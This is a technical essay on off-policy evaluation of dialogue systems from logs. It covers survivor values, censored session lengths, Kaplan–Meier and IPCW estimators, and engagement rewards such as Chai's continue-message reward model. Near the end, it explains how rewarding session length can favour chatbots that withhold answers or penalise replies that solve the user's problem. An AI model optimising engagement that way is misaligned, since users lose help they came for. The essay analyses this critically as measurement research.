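### The survivor value

Chu, Yang and Lu (2023), in *Multiply Robust Off-policy Evaluation and Learning under Truncation by Death*, apply this idea to off-policy evaluation. They consider a single choice between two options, 0 and 1. X is what the evaluator knows about a person beforehand, π(X) is the probability that the policy chooses option 1, and Y(0) and Y(1) are the person's outcomes under each option. The survivor value function is

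V(π) = E[π(X) × Y(1) + (1 − π(X)) × Y(0) | would stay under both options]

This is the policy's average outcome among people who would stay whichever option they got. To estimate it from a log, Chu and colleagues rely mainly on three assumptions:

- **No hidden confounding:** X includes everything that influenced both the logged choice and its results. Random assignment guarantees this.
- **Monotonicity:** anyone who would stay under option 0 would also stay under option 1.
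- **Principal ignorability:** among people with the same X, option 1 gives the same average outcome to those who would stay under both options as to those who would stay only under option 1.

Option 0 is system A and option 1 is system B. Under monotonicity, all 40 people who stayed with A would also stay with B, so A's success rate among users who would stay with either system is 50%. The 60 users who stayed with B include 40 people like these and 20 who would have left A. Under principal ignorability, the evaluator can take B's success rate for each type of user and average these rates, weighting each by that type's share of those who stayed with A.

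Suppose half of the users open with a simple question and half with a complex one.

| | Simple question | Complex question |
|---|---|---|
| Users of each system | 50 | 50 |
| Stayed with A | 10 | 30 |
| A's success at turn 2 | 80% | 40% |
| Stayed with B | 30 | 30 |
| B's success at turn 2 | 90% | 70% |

B's survivor value is (10 × 90% + 30 × 70%) / 40 = 75%. This is lower than its raw rate of 80% because simple questions make up half of B's second turns but only a quarter of A's.

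Principal ignorability is doubtful here. A settles most simple questions at turn 1, so the 10 that remain are probably trickier, and B might solve fewer than 90% of them. *Policy evaluation and learning with partially identified utility under truncation by death* (Huang and Jiang, 2026) drops this assumption and calculates the lowest and highest values that fit the data. B failed on three simple questions. B's survivor value is 70% if all three came from users who would also stay with A, and 77.5% if none did. Without information about the opening question, the range would be 70% to 100%.

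Rubin also recommends using facts recorded before treatment to identify the strata, and notes that later measurements do not help in the same way because the treatment affects them. In dialogue, these facts include the user's opening message but not their mood after the first reply.

Huang and Jiang still assume monotonicity, which in this example means that everyone who left B after turn 1 would also have left A then. That includes the 30 people who left B with unsolved problems. Only 10 people left A without a solution, so A would have solved the problem at turn 1 for at least 20 of those 30. This is possible, but an evaluator would need a good reason to believe it. In Rubin's example, monotonicity is false, and the bounds that rely on it put the drug's effect between −150 and 0 when the true effect is +200.

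### Multiple robustness and the experiments

Chu and colleagues' estimator combines three models fitted to the log. The first predicts which option a person received and whether the log recorded what happened to them, the second predicts whether they stayed, and the third predicts the outcome for those who stayed. If any two of the models are correct, the estimate approaches the true survivor value as the log grows. This property, called multiple robustness, does not protect against a failure of monotonicity or principal ignorability.

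The estimator was tested on simulated logs of 2,000 people, with about 15% of the records cut short for other reasons. Across three target policies, its root mean squared error was between 0.075 and 0.117, even when one of the three models was deliberately given a wrong formula. Three standard methods had errors between 0.345 and 0.872, but part of their error comes from estimating a different quantity, the average for everyone. The simulated outcomes depended only on recorded characteristics and random noise, so principal ignorability was true by construction.

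Chu and colleagues then analyzed 798 patients with severe sepsis. The choice was whether to use mechanical ventilation, and the outcome was an organ failure score after 48 hours. Over 50 random splits of the data, policies learned with their method came closer to the best achievable survivor value than policies learned with a standard method. But Chu and colleagues measured this with their own estimator, so the test was not independent.

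The analysis of the hospital data also depends heavily on its assumptions. One is monotonicity, which here means that ventilation never causes a death. Yet 199 of the 496 ventilated patients died within 48 hours, compared with 41 of the 302 others. Doctors probably ventilated the sickest patients, so these numbers do not disprove the assumption, but the analysis relies on seven baseline measurements to account for the difference between the groups.

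### One decision or many turns

Chu and colleagues' method covers one decision. *Evaluating and Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Truncation by Death* (Park, Lu and Yang, 2025) extends it to several. Two successive choices between two options give four possible treatment sequences. A person might survive or die under each, so there are 16 strata. With three choices there are 256, and with five there are more than four billion. The survivor value is defined only for people who would survive every sequence. Park and colleagues acknowledge that as the number of decisions grows, the assumptions become harder to check and the models harder to fit.

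In free conversation, a language model could write almost anything, including replies that would make anyone leave, so probably nobody would stay through every possible sequence of replies. An evaluator can avoid this problem by treating the choice of system as the only decision and comparing results at one chosen turn.

The group of users who would stay with either system still changes from turn to turn. People who would reach turn 5 with both systems are probably more patient than those who would only reach turn 2, so a rise in the success rate between those turns may have nothing to do with the replies. Zhao, Stensrud and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference for All*, give the same warning about comparing groups of survivors at different times.

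The log must also contain users of both systems, because the evaluator has to model who stays with each. The method therefore cannot by itself evaluate a system that nobody has used. It would suit a company that has two live systems and wants to evaluate a rule that uses the opening message to assign each new user to one of them.

### A group that nobody can identify

Stensrud and colleagues object that nobody can observe who belongs to the group that would stay with either system, because membership depends on what a person would do under two treatments and each person receives only one. The group may not exist, or it may be highly unusual. They also point out that no real experiment could disprove the assumptions behind the usual estimates. In dialogue, the group would consist of people whose problems neither system solves at turn 1 and who are patient enough to continue. Improving either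 system's first reply could change who belongs to the group.

In a published panel discussion, *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen complained that researchers have no idea which people would catch HIV whether or not they were vaccinated. Devan Mehrotra, whose team had used this group for the main analysis of a major vaccine trial, defended the choice. The vaccine in that trial was not very likely to prevent infection. If a vaccine barely affects who gets infected, the people observed to be infected are nearly the same as those who would be infected either way.

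Kahan and colleagues describe an even easier case, a trial of two ways of giving fluids during emergency bowel surgery. Some operations are cancelled after random assignment but before any fluids are given, so the method of giving them is unlikely to affect who has surgery. Excluding patients whose operations were cancelled is therefore reasonable. Similar reasoning applies to users who close a chat window before the first reply appears, but not to users who leave because of that reply.

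The survivor value can also reward a system for driving people away. Suppose system D loses 95 of every 100 users after turn 1 and solves the problems of all five who stay. If those five would also have stayed with B, the comparison includes only them, and D scores 100%.

### Reporting the survivor value beside the rate of staying

Supporters reply that the survivor value should be read alongside the survival rate. Huang and Jiang report both because a policy can have a high survivor value while causing deaths in other strata. System D's 100% would appear beside a staying rate of 5%. When choosing a policy, Huang and Jiang also require its survival rate to be at least as high as that of an existing policy. Chu and colleagues suggest a similar minimum for policies that apply to everyone. Wang and colleagues, who prefer to estimate what the value would have been if nobody had left, object that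 such constraints force the evaluator to balance two goals.

Reporting both the survivor value and the staying rate works better in medicine than in dialogue, because survival is good for patients but a second turn is not always good for users. In the example with simple and complex questions, B has the higher survivor value (75% against 50%) and the higher staying rate (60% against 40%), but A solved more problems in total (70 against 58). Neither measure counts the problems A solved at turn 1.

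An evaluator could instead count only abandonment as leaving, and ask whether the session eventually solved the problem. A now keeps more users than B after turn 1, 90 compared with 70. If A would keep everyone whom B keeps, the comparison covers 70 of every 100 users. B solves 83% of their problems, and A solves between 71% and 100%, so the survivor value no longer shows which system is better for the shared group. This version makes more sense for dialogue, but it again requires the evaluator to know who left satisfied.

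### Comparisons that avoid the hidden group

Zhao and colleagues propose comparing each person over the period they would have survived under both treatments. In a dialogue evaluation, someone who would stay for three turns with A and five with B would be compared on the first three turns, and the evaluator would describe the two extra turns with B separately. Every user gets a first reply, so everyone is included in the comparison, and problems that A solves at turn 1 count. The evaluator still has to infer how long each person would have stayed with the system they didn't use, which requires further assumptions.

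Stensrud and colleagues suggest dividing a treatment into a part that affects survival and a part that affects only the outcome, then varying the second while keeping the first fixed. For example, chemists might modify a cancer drug so that it no longer causes nausea but still attacks the tumor.

Because replies come one at a time, a company could easily give every user A's first reply, then randomly assign those who write back to receive their second reply from A or B. The second reply cannot affect who reached turn 2, so the two groups would be similar, and the company could identify the people in them. The comparison would show which system continues better after A's first reply, but B might do better after its own.

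## Estimating session length when some sessions are still open

Every session has a length, so evaluators can compare two systems on length without working out which users would have stayed with both. They can use the time until a user stops coming back in the same way. The user's departure is then the event they want to time, and any gaps in the data come from the log.

A log sometimes gives only a lower limit on how long a session lasts or how long someone keeps using a system. This happens when a company copies its data at midnight while some people are still chatting, or when a system closes every conversation after a fixed number of turns. It also happens when someone last used an assistant a week before the cut-off date, because they may have given up on it or may return later. Less information is lost in these cases than in missing-data problems, where the quality of the turns after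 a user leaves is completely unknown.

### How an inactivity rule makes sessions

Users rarely announce that they have finished, so evaluators usually treat a session as over after a fixed period of silence. In the Agnes AI experiment, the length of this period hardly affected the comparison between personas. Li and colleagues found that the warm persona raised the number of sessions by 8.1% under their 30-minute rule, 7.3% under a 60-minute rule and 7.1% under a 90-minute rule. Total chat rounds rose by 24.2% under every rule, so rounds per session rose by about 15% under the 30-minute rule and 16% under the other two.

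Other results depend more on the time cutoff. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *The New Shape of Search*, studied people in the United States and Britain who let software record their browsing and their use of assistants such as ChatGPT. The share of assistant sessions with no other web activity was 46.9% with a 15-minute cutoff, 37.8% with 30 minutes and 29.2% with 60 minutes. They found no natural break at 30 minutes either. After the last exchange with the assistant, 32.3% of sessions had another web visit within 15 minutes, 39.7% within 30 minutes and 50.5% within an hour.

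Researchers disagreed about the timeout long before chatbots were common. *What's in a Session* (2010) reports that the number of web sessions and their duration both changed steadily with the timeout, and calls the choice "purely arbitrary". Halfaker, Keyes and colleagues (2014), in *User Session Identification Based on Strong Regularities in Inter-activity Time*, found enough regularity in games, searches, page views and volunteer work to recommend a timeout of about an hour. Yang, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Session Termination and Retention on X from Fine-Grained Interaction Logs*, followed their approach on the social network X. They fitted overlapping bell curves to the logarithms of the gaps between a user's actions, then put the boundary at 202 seconds, where a gap was equally likely to fall within a session or between two. The method may find a sensible boundary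 for one service that is far too long or too short for another.

A fixed rule can also favour one system over another. Suppose one tutoring bot explains a topic and another sets an exercise that takes 40 minutes. When the student returns with a solution, a 30-minute rule starts a new session, so the second bot appears to have two short sessions instead of one long one. Using the service's own conversation records would avoid this, but they do not match inactivity rules closely. In Iannelli and Ai's data, at least 12% of the sessions under the 30-minute rule combined several conversations from the assistants' records.

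### A Kaplan–Meier estimate for ten sessions

Suppose an evaluator copies a log when seven of ten sessions have ended and three are still open. The ended sessions lasted 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 8 turns. The open ones have reached 3, 3 and 4 turns.

The average length of the ended sessions is 3.0 turns. Including the open sessions at their current length raises it to 3.1. *A Recurrent Neural Network Survival Model* (2018), which predicts when people will return to a website, explains why both kinds of average are too low. Long sessions are more likely to be open at the cut-off, so leaving out open sessions removes a larger share of long sessions than short ones. Counting open sessions at their current length leaves out any turns still to come.

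The Kaplan–Meier estimator uses a session at each turn where the log records what the user did next. If a session is still open after three turns, the log shows that the user continued after turns 1 and 2, but not whether they would continue after turn 3. The session therefore counts towards the estimated hazard at turns 1 and 2 only.

| Turn | Sessions with a known outcome | Ended here | Hazard | Share lasting beyond this turn |
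|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.225 |
| 5 to 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Six sessions reach turn 3, but two are still open at that turn. Of the other four, one ended there, so the hazard is 0.25 and the survival function falls from 0.60 to 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45. Adding the survival probabilities, starting with 1 for the first turn, gives an expected length of 3.75 turns, 21% above the average that counts open sessions at their current length.

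The calculation assumes that open sessions will continue in the same way as other sessions that reached the same turn. It also relies heavily on the single eight-turn session, which is the only evidence about turns 5 to 8 and accounts for 0.9 of the 3.75 turns. If that session were open too, the survival function would never reach zero and we could not determine the mean from the log.

Evaluators can avoid this problem by reporting the restricted mean survival time, which is the average number of turns per session, counting turns only up to a chosen limit, τ. With τ = 4, it is 1 + 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.45 = 2.85 turns.

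In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) offered AI agents a small reward at any of 20 steps or a larger one for waiting until the end. More than 80% of the agents never took the small reward, so nobody knows how long they would have waited. The study therefore needed a restricted mean, which counts waiting time only up to step 20. It was 16.47 steps.

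### Modelling the hazard turn by turn

The Kaplan–Meier estimate describes a group of sessions as a whole. To learn how the hazard depends on the system, the opening question or the latest reply, an evaluator can make a table with one row for each turn whose outcome is known from the log, and mark the rows where a session ended. The ten sessions above produce 28 rows, seven of them marked as endings. An open session contributes rows only for turns with known outcomes, so the evaluator does not have to guess its final length.

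Bogdanov and colleagues fit a logistic regression to rows of this kind:

log(h / (1 − h)) = α(t) + β × x

Here h is the hazard, x is a feature such as the system in use, and α(t) takes a separate value at each turn, so the baseline hazard can have any shape. The coefficient β changes the odds of ending by the same factor at every turn. If x is 1 for a new system and β is −0.69, the new system halves the odds, so a baseline hazard of 0.5 (odds of 1) becomes 0.33, and a baseline hazard of 0.2 (odds of 0.25) becomes 0.11. Evaluators who know why sessions ended can also fit a separate hazard for each cause.

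The Cox proportional hazards model, the standard choice for continuous time, multiplies the hazard itself:

h(t | x) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

The factor exp(β) is the hazard ratio, and "proportional" means that it stays the same over time. With a ratio of 0.5, a user of the new system who reaches any given turn is half as likely to leave there as a user of the old system who reaches the same turn. In real conversations the ratio may change, since a friendly greeting could keep people from leaving at turn 1 but have no effect by turn 10.

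Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, studied conversations in which language models faced up to eight challenges to a correct answer. They measured the time to the model's first wrong answer and treated conversations that reached the limit without one as open. The assumption of constant hazard ratios failed for several measures of how much the prompts changed in meaning. Models in which features stretch or shrink the time to the first wrong answer predicted the probability of reaching each turn without one much more accurately than models that assume constant hazard ratios.

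Yang and colleagues treated the end of the session as the event in their survival model. They recorded 15,716 sessions by 215 American users of X over four weeks and counted how often the user scrolled, read posts in detail, liked or shared in each session. On later sessions by the same users, a Cox model based on these counts correctly predicted which of two sessions would last longer about 76% of the time, compared with 62% for a model that used only the share of active behaviour. Sessions with more scrolling tended to end sooner.

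They treated none of the sessions as open because "sessions always end". With a 202-second timeout, this does little harm. Each user can have at most one open session when recording stops, so at most 215 sessions, or 1.4% of the total, could be open. The counts appear to cover the whole session, which is a more serious problem. Longer sessions tend to have higher counts, so the counts partly reveal the duration that the model is supposed to predict. A turn-level model avoids this if each row contains only what had happened by that turn.

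A similar problem may explain a strange result in *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of chat histories that 36 students donated. In its Cox model, inconsistent answers from ChatGPT had a hazard ratio of 0.01 for giving up the tool, which implies that students who received them were much less likely to quit. But in a separate regression, such answers predicted less use the following week. Students who use ChatGPT for longer have more chances to receive an inconsistent answer, which could produce the low ratio. The Cox model also treats all 36 students as having given up, although each history stops because the student donated it.

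### Whether users come back after a bad answer

Open cases are much more common when the outcome is a return visit. In *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*, Xiu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) sampled one request from each of about 14,000 smartphone users and had reviewers judge whether the assistant's response was helpful. They measured the time until each user's next request, but some users had not made another request when the data ended.

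They replaced each user's partly observed outcome with a pseudo-observation, the amount that user contributes to the Kaplan–Meier estimate. For n users it is

n × (estimate with everyone) − (n − 1) × (estimate without this user)

In the ten-session example, the pseudo-observation for whether a session lasts beyond turn 3 is 0 for a session that ended at turn 1 and 0.75 for an open session with three turns so far. The 0.75 is the estimated share of sessions reaching turn 3 that go on to a fourth turn. Once every user has a pseudo-observation, researchers can use ordinary weighting methods as if no session were open.

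Xiu and colleagues weighted users so that those who received helpful responses and those who received unhelpful ones were similar in device, type of request and earlier activity. They estimate that an unhelpful response lowered the probability of returning by up to 3.2 percentage points, with the largest effect about 24 hours later. After about a week they could no longer detect a difference. The estimate could still be wrong if the groups differed in ways the log did not record.

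### Estimating a new policy's survival from a censored log

Kubota, Takahashi and Saito (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes under Censoring*, combine this kind of correction with importance weights. They consider one action a for each person, given recorded features x. L is the true time until the event, and C is the time when the log stops following that person. The log contains the smaller of the two,

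T = min(L, C)

and whether the event occurred. For a session, L is its true length, and C is the last turn after which the log could show whether the user continued.

Let S(t) be the probability that L > t, and G(t) the probability that C > t, both given x and a. The target policy's value at t is the share of sessions that would last beyond turn t under that policy, which is the average of S(t) over the people it would serve and the actions it would choose.

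A naive evaluator takes the importance weight, multiplies it by 1 if T is greater than t and by 0 otherwise, and averages over the log. But T exceeds t only if both L and C do. If L and C are independent given x and a, this has probability S(t) × G(t), so the bias is

S(t) × G(t) − S(t) = S(t) × (G(t) − 1)

averaged in the same way as the value. If 60% of sessions last beyond turn t and each has a 70% chance of still being under observation then, the naive estimate is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. It is 0.18 too low, and a larger log does not help.

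With the same G(t), a system that keeps 30% of its users gets an estimate of 0.21, which is 0.09 too low. The estimate for the system with longer sessions is too low by twice as much, so the gap between the two systems shrinks from 0.30 to 0.21. Their order at this turn does not change.

The order of the systems' mean lengths can change, however, because the log covers fewer sessions through to later turns. Suppose no session has more than three turns. System P keeps 80% of its users beyond turn 1 and 10% beyond turn 2, for a mean of 1.9 turns. System Q keeps 50% beyond turn 1, all of whom also continue beyond turn 2, for a mean of 2.0. If G is 0.9 at turn 1 and 0.5 at turn 2 for both systems, the naive means are 1 + 0.72 + 0.05 = 1.77 for P and 1 + 0.45 + 0.25 = 1.70 for Q, so P appears to have the longer sessions.

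The naive survival estimate is too low even if the log stops at random. Kubota and colleagues contrast this with the problem Wang and colleagues studied, where ignorable dropout needs no correction.

### The two corrected estimators

The simpler correction, called IPCW-IPS, divides each observation by the probability that the log would still be following that person:

(1/n) × Σ w × 1[T > t] / G(t)

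The term 1[T > t] is 1 if T exceeds t and 0 otherwise. In the example with equal policies, w is 1, and the log records 42 of 100 sessions as lasting beyond turn t. Each counts as 1/0.7, or about 1.43 sessions, which brings the total back to 60. The evaluator estimates G with an ordinary survival model in which the end of observation is the event.

The correction adds noise, especially when the log covers few people up to time t. For a given x and a, the variance of the corrected observation is S/G − S². If S is 0.6, the variance is 0.24 when the log covers everyone up to time t (G = 1), 0.50 when G is 0.7, and 5.64 when G is 0.1.

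IPCW-DR reduces the noise by adding a model Ŝ that predicts survival. For each person, it averages the model's predictions over the actions that the target policy might choose, then adds

w × (1[T > t] / G(t) − Ŝ(x, a, t))

This second term uses the logged action to correct the model's errors. If the model always predicts 0.5 when the true value is 0.6, the term adds 0.1 on average.

The estimator is doubly robust, meaning that it is right on average if either the logging probabilities or the survival model is correct, but only if G is also correct. Suppose the evaluator believes that the log follows 90% of people to turn t when it really follows 70%. Even if the survival model correctly predicts 0.6, the correction term then pulls the estimate down to (0.6 × 0.7)/0.9 = 0.47 on average. For either method, the restricted mean is the sum of the survival estimates from turn 0 to turn τ − 1.

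In simulations with ten possible actions, Kubota and colleagues varied the size of the log from 500 to 10,000 people and the share of people with censored outcomes from 10% to 50%. The errors of the corrected estimates fell steadily as the log grew, but the bias of the naive estimates did not shrink. The simulated censoring depended only on x and a, which guaranteed that the independence assumption held.

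They also used data from a Starbucks customer rewards app. The action was one of ten types of promotional offer, and the event was the customer's first purchase afterwards, so shorter times were better. Real logs do not show what a customer would have done with a different offer, so they fitted a model to the data and treated its predictions, with some changes, as the truth. They then stopped observation earlier, on average, for older and richer customers.

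| Estimator | Mean squared error | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival model alone | 30.7 | 29.2 | 1.5 |
| Naive importance weighting | 216.7 | 213.7 | 3.1 |
| Naive doubly robust | 190.1 | 188.5 | 1.6 |
| IPCW-IPS | 11.8 | 1.4 | 10.5 |
| IPCW-DR | 10.7 | 4.4 | 6.4 |

The corrected estimates were noisier but much closer to the truth. The correction made less difference when the researchers used the estimators to train policies for choosing offers within a budget. Policies trained with the naive estimators had restricted mean times of 39.6 and 39.1, compared with 39.4 and 38.2 for policies trained with the corrected estimators. A team would have needed the correction to predict when customers would buy, but would have gained little from it if it only wanted to choose offers well.

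### From one decision to a whole conversation

A Starbucks customer in this experiment receives one offer, but a user of a dialogue system receives many replies, and each can affect whether they stay. If the log contains sessions with every system being compared, an evaluator can treat the choice of system as the only decision, as with the survivor value.

In principle, an evaluator could extend the method to individual replies. Whether a session lasts beyond turn t depends only on the replies up to turn t, so the evaluator could multiply the ratios for those turns, divide by the probability that the log still follows the session, and add the results over turns. This is per-decision importance sampling with a reward of 1 for each turn and a correction for censoring. Kubota and colleagues did not test it, and its estimates would have the high variance that long products of ratios usually produce.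 The few long sessions that resembled the target policy's would also need large censoring weights.

Cho, Holloway and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-stage optimal dynamic treatment regimes for survival outcomes with dependent censoring*, allow several decisions per person. They look for the sequence of medical treatments that maximises survival, which is a different task from estimating the value of a given dialogue policy.

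Independence is also harder to defend in some logs than in others. A cut-off date is relatively safe because it does not depend on how the conversation is going. Even so, late-evening conversations may be unusually long and are more likely to be open at midnight, so the features should include the starting time. Waiting for the sessions to finish is better still. Iannelli and Ai included sessions that began in February and kept an extra hour of data from March to follow those that ran past the end of the month.

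A limit of 15 turns causes a different problem because G falls to zero at the same point for every session, leaving no sessions longer than 15 turns to reweight. The restricted mean up to 15 turns can still be estimated from the log, but the log contains no information about what would have happened later.

A daily message allowance can violate independence. Someone who used most of their allowance in the morning will run out sooner in an afternoon session, and probably also tends to have long conversations. If the recorded features omit the morning's use, the estimate treats this person as typical and is too low. If the limit applies to the amount of text, a wordier system reaches it in fewer turns, so G also depends on the replies.

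An inactivity timeout can bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Suppose users who continue write back after one minute, and a session is logged as over only after 30 minutes of inactivity. If a quarter of sessions end at a given turn, they appear open there for 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 minutes for every 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 minutes from sessions that continue. At a random cut-off, about 91% of the sessions that look open at that turn have already ended. The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that only 25% have, so it overestimates session length. Logging for another 30 minutes would show which of these users wrote back.

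## The case for treating a longer session as a better one

Some developers treat session length as a measure of quality in its own right. By this measure, system B is better than system A in the example with 200 users, because B's sessions average 1.6 turns and A's average 1.4, even though A solves more problems.

The view that a longer session is a better one is most common among developers of social chatbots, which people use for entertainment or company. These users come for the conversation itself, unlike a customer seeking a refund, who wants it to be over. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, argue that a social chatbot's purpose is to entertain, and that people who enjoy its replies will talk for longer and come back more often. If the chatbot is dull or broken, they close it. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024)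 names user engagement as its main objective. It describes retention, the share of users who are active a given number of days after joining, as the industry standard.

Length is also easier to collect than opinions, and it is available for every session, including those of users who would never answer a survey. Human raters are slow and expensive, and comparing replies with a reference answer penalises creative replies. Chai Research, the company behind the work by Irvine and colleagues, asks its users to rate 5% of replies, but 84.3% of the ratings are four stars, the highest mark, so they do little to distinguish good replies from very good ones.

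Session length is also convenient for evaluation from logs. If each turn earns a reward of 1, a system's value is its expected session length, and the log contains the full reward of every session that has ended. A positive reward per turn can favor systems that withhold answers to prolong the session, but supporters can reply that small talk rarely has an answer to withhold.

### Long conversations in the Alexa Prize

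*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that a Montreal team built for the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition for bots that chat aloud about popular topics. The system's 22 programs propose replies, and a policy chooses among them. The team trained the policy in several ways and used conversation length as a second measure of success, alongside the score from 1 to 5 that users could give at the end.

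One version, the off-policy learner, was trained on a few thousand logged conversations. It divided each user's score equally among the turns, set a turn's share to zero if the user's next remark was negative, and weighted each turn by that turn's importance weight alone. The main competing version, Q-learning, was trained in simulated conversations, with rewards from a model that predicted crowdworkers' ratings of single replies. Neither method rewarded length directly.

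The team compared the two policies in three live tests, each with users assigned at random. Length here counts the remarks of both sides, so it is about twice the number of turns.

| Test | Policy | Length | Negative user remarks | User score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off-policy learner | 37.5 | 6.3% | 2.86 |
| 1 | Q-learning | 30.3 | 5.4% | 3.15 |
| 2 | Off-policy learner | 34.5 | 8.0% | 3.06 |
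| 2 | Q-learning | 31.8 | 7.6% | 2.92 |
| 3 | Off-policy learner | 30.9 | 7.4% | 3.03 |
| 3 | Q-learning | 33.7 | 6.7% | 3.06 |

In the first test, the off-policy learner had the longest conversations of the six policies, which Serban and colleagues took as a sign that it was highly engaging. They also noticed a slightly higher share of negative remarks in its conversations, and suggested that some users were repeating a question in the hope of a better reply. But the margins of error are so wide that chance could explain all three differences in length, and the order reverses in the third test. Scores differed significantly only in the first test, where the policy with shorter conversations scored higher.

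Results from the whole competition fit the view better. The finalist teams averaged 26 remarks per conversation and a score of 3.31, against 22 remarks and 2.81 for the other teams. Within the first test, however, the shortest and longest conversations scored highest. Averaged over the six policies, the score was 3.1 for conversations of fewer than 10 remarks, 2.6 for 10 to 19, 2.7 for 20 to 39 and 3.1 for 40 or more.

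The high scores for very short conversations may be misleading, because users could avoid giving a score by closing the application. Serban and colleagues acknowledge that users who did so were probably less satisfied. Session length is supposed to make up for such missing scores, but the team excluded unscored conversations from its evaluation, so the average lengths omit the same users.

### An estimate of length that cannot detect a change in length

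Before the live tests, Serban and colleagues had also estimated conversation lengths from logs. They gave every turn a reward of 1 and multiplied it by the importance weight of that turn alone. The estimates for the five trained policies ranged from 3.7 to 10.1 system replies, not counting fixed answers to standard questions. The off-policy learner had the highest estimate, and Q-learning had the second highest, at 8.3. In the first live test, the off-policy learner had the longest conversations of the five, but Q-learning came fourth.

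The method could have predicted the order only by luck. Given the conversation so far, the ratio for one turn averages 1 over the logging policy's replies. The average sum of these ratios over a session therefore equals the average length of the logged sessions, for any target policy whose replies the log covers. Counting turn 3 correctly also requires the ratios for turns 1 and 2, because those replies influenced whether turn 3 took place.

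The differences between the estimates probably came from chance and from replies that the log did not cover. Training may also have contributed, since the off-policy learner was trained to maximise a sum built from the same weights. The estimated user scores have the same defect. The ratio of estimated score to estimated length is between 0.24 and 0.26 for all five policies, so the scores add almost no information to the lengths. Serban and colleagues warn that shortening the weights biases both estimates, and advise readers to treat both with caution.

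### Length as one reward among eight

Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, went further and trained a bot to produce long conversations. They put more than 40 dialogue models online, logged what people wrote to them, and later calculated various rewards from the logs, so they could train one bot per reward on the same data. A penalty for straying too far from an ordinary language model kept the bots' sentences realistic.

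For a conversation of N utterances, the length reward for utterance n was

γ^(N−n) × N

where γ is the discount factor. Every reply in a long conversation shares in the credit, and replies near the end receive the most.

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), an earlier version of the work, describes the comparison's design. The log contained 14,232 pairs of user message and reply. Ninety paid workers talked with the trained bots for at least three turns each and gave 718 sets of ratings, each covering five questions on a scale from 1 to 7. The table lists the overall quality rating and the total of all five ratings.

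| Reward used in training | Quality | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Positive mood in the user's messages | 2.47 | 15.40 |
| Bot asks questions | 2.29 | 14.71 |
| Number of words the user types | 2.11 | 13.70 |
| User's mood improves | 2.02 | 13.60 |
| Conversation length | 2.20 | 13.57 |
| Users' votes for and against replies | 2.14 | 13.00 |
| User laughter | 1.96 | 12.98 |
| Reply close in meaning to the user's message | 1.93 | 12.43 |
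| None (the original language model) | 3.11 | 18.59 |

The bot trained on conversation length ranked fifth of eight on total score and third on quality. The margins of error on the totals are between 1.4 and 1.9 points, so its total is hard to distinguish from most of the others. It did slightly better than the bot trained on users' explicit votes, which supports the argument that length is at least as useful as those votes. But all eight bots scored below the original model. Jaques and colleagues found more repetition in their trained bots, and suspect that training on a small log narrowed what the bots would say.

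They also checked which rewards were higher for replies that users had voted for. The reward for length was not higher for these replies, so they left it out of the combined reward for their main experiments.

A supporter of length could object that this was a poor test because the raters were paid and had to keep talking for a minimum number of turns. Also, when γ is small, the formula can give an opening utterance less reward if it leads to a longer conversation. With γ = 0.5, the discount that Jaques and colleagues list for training, the opening of a 4-utterance conversation gets a reward of 0.5³ × 4 = 0.5, while the opening of a 10-utterance conversation gets 0.5⁹ × 10, or about 0.02. With γ = 0.95, the rewards would be 3.4 and 6.3, so the opening of the longer conversation would get more, as it should.

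### Chai's reward for getting another message

Irvine and colleagues had much more data, and their users were free to leave. Chai's app lets people talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or figures from fiction. The chatbot in their experiments was a language model with 6 billion parameters, trained further on novels. It generated four candidate replies to each message, a smaller reward model scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one.

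The reward model was trained on labels computed from the logs, without human judgement. A reply received the label 1 if the user sent at least K messages after it, and 0 otherwise. With K = 1, the label shows whether the user wrote back at all.

This makes the reward model a model of the hazard of ending. When it learns to predict the K = 1 label for a reply at turn t, it estimates

P(T > t | T ≥ t, conversation, reply) = 1 − h(t | conversation, reply)

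Like the turn-by-turn regression in survival analysis, the scoring model estimates the hazard, which is the chance that a user still in the conversation leaves at a given turn, but it takes the text as input instead of a few chosen features. Showing the user the highest-scoring candidate means choosing the reply with the lowest estimated hazard.

Like the hazard, the label takes no account of why a session ended. Applied to the first replies in the example with 200 users, it gives:

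| First reply | System A | System B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the problem, and the user left | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Did not solve it, and the user left | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Did not solve it, and the user continued | 40 | 60 | 1 |

Every second reply also receives a 0, because no session in the example goes past turn 2. All 128 replies that solved a problem therefore have the same label as those that drove users away. Every reply labeled 1 left the problem unsolved, so a reward model trained on these sessions would learn to give lower scores to replies that solve the problem.

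Social chat is a more favourable setting because many sessions end for reasons unrelated to the reply, such as the user's bus arriving or bedtime. Suppose that such interruptions stop 20% of users at a given point in the conversation, and that two candidate replies would keep 90% and 70% of the rest. The chances of another message are then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Interruptions lower both scores but leave the better candidate ahead. They also add noise, so the model needs more data. The ranking goes wrong only when a good reply gives the user a reason to stop.

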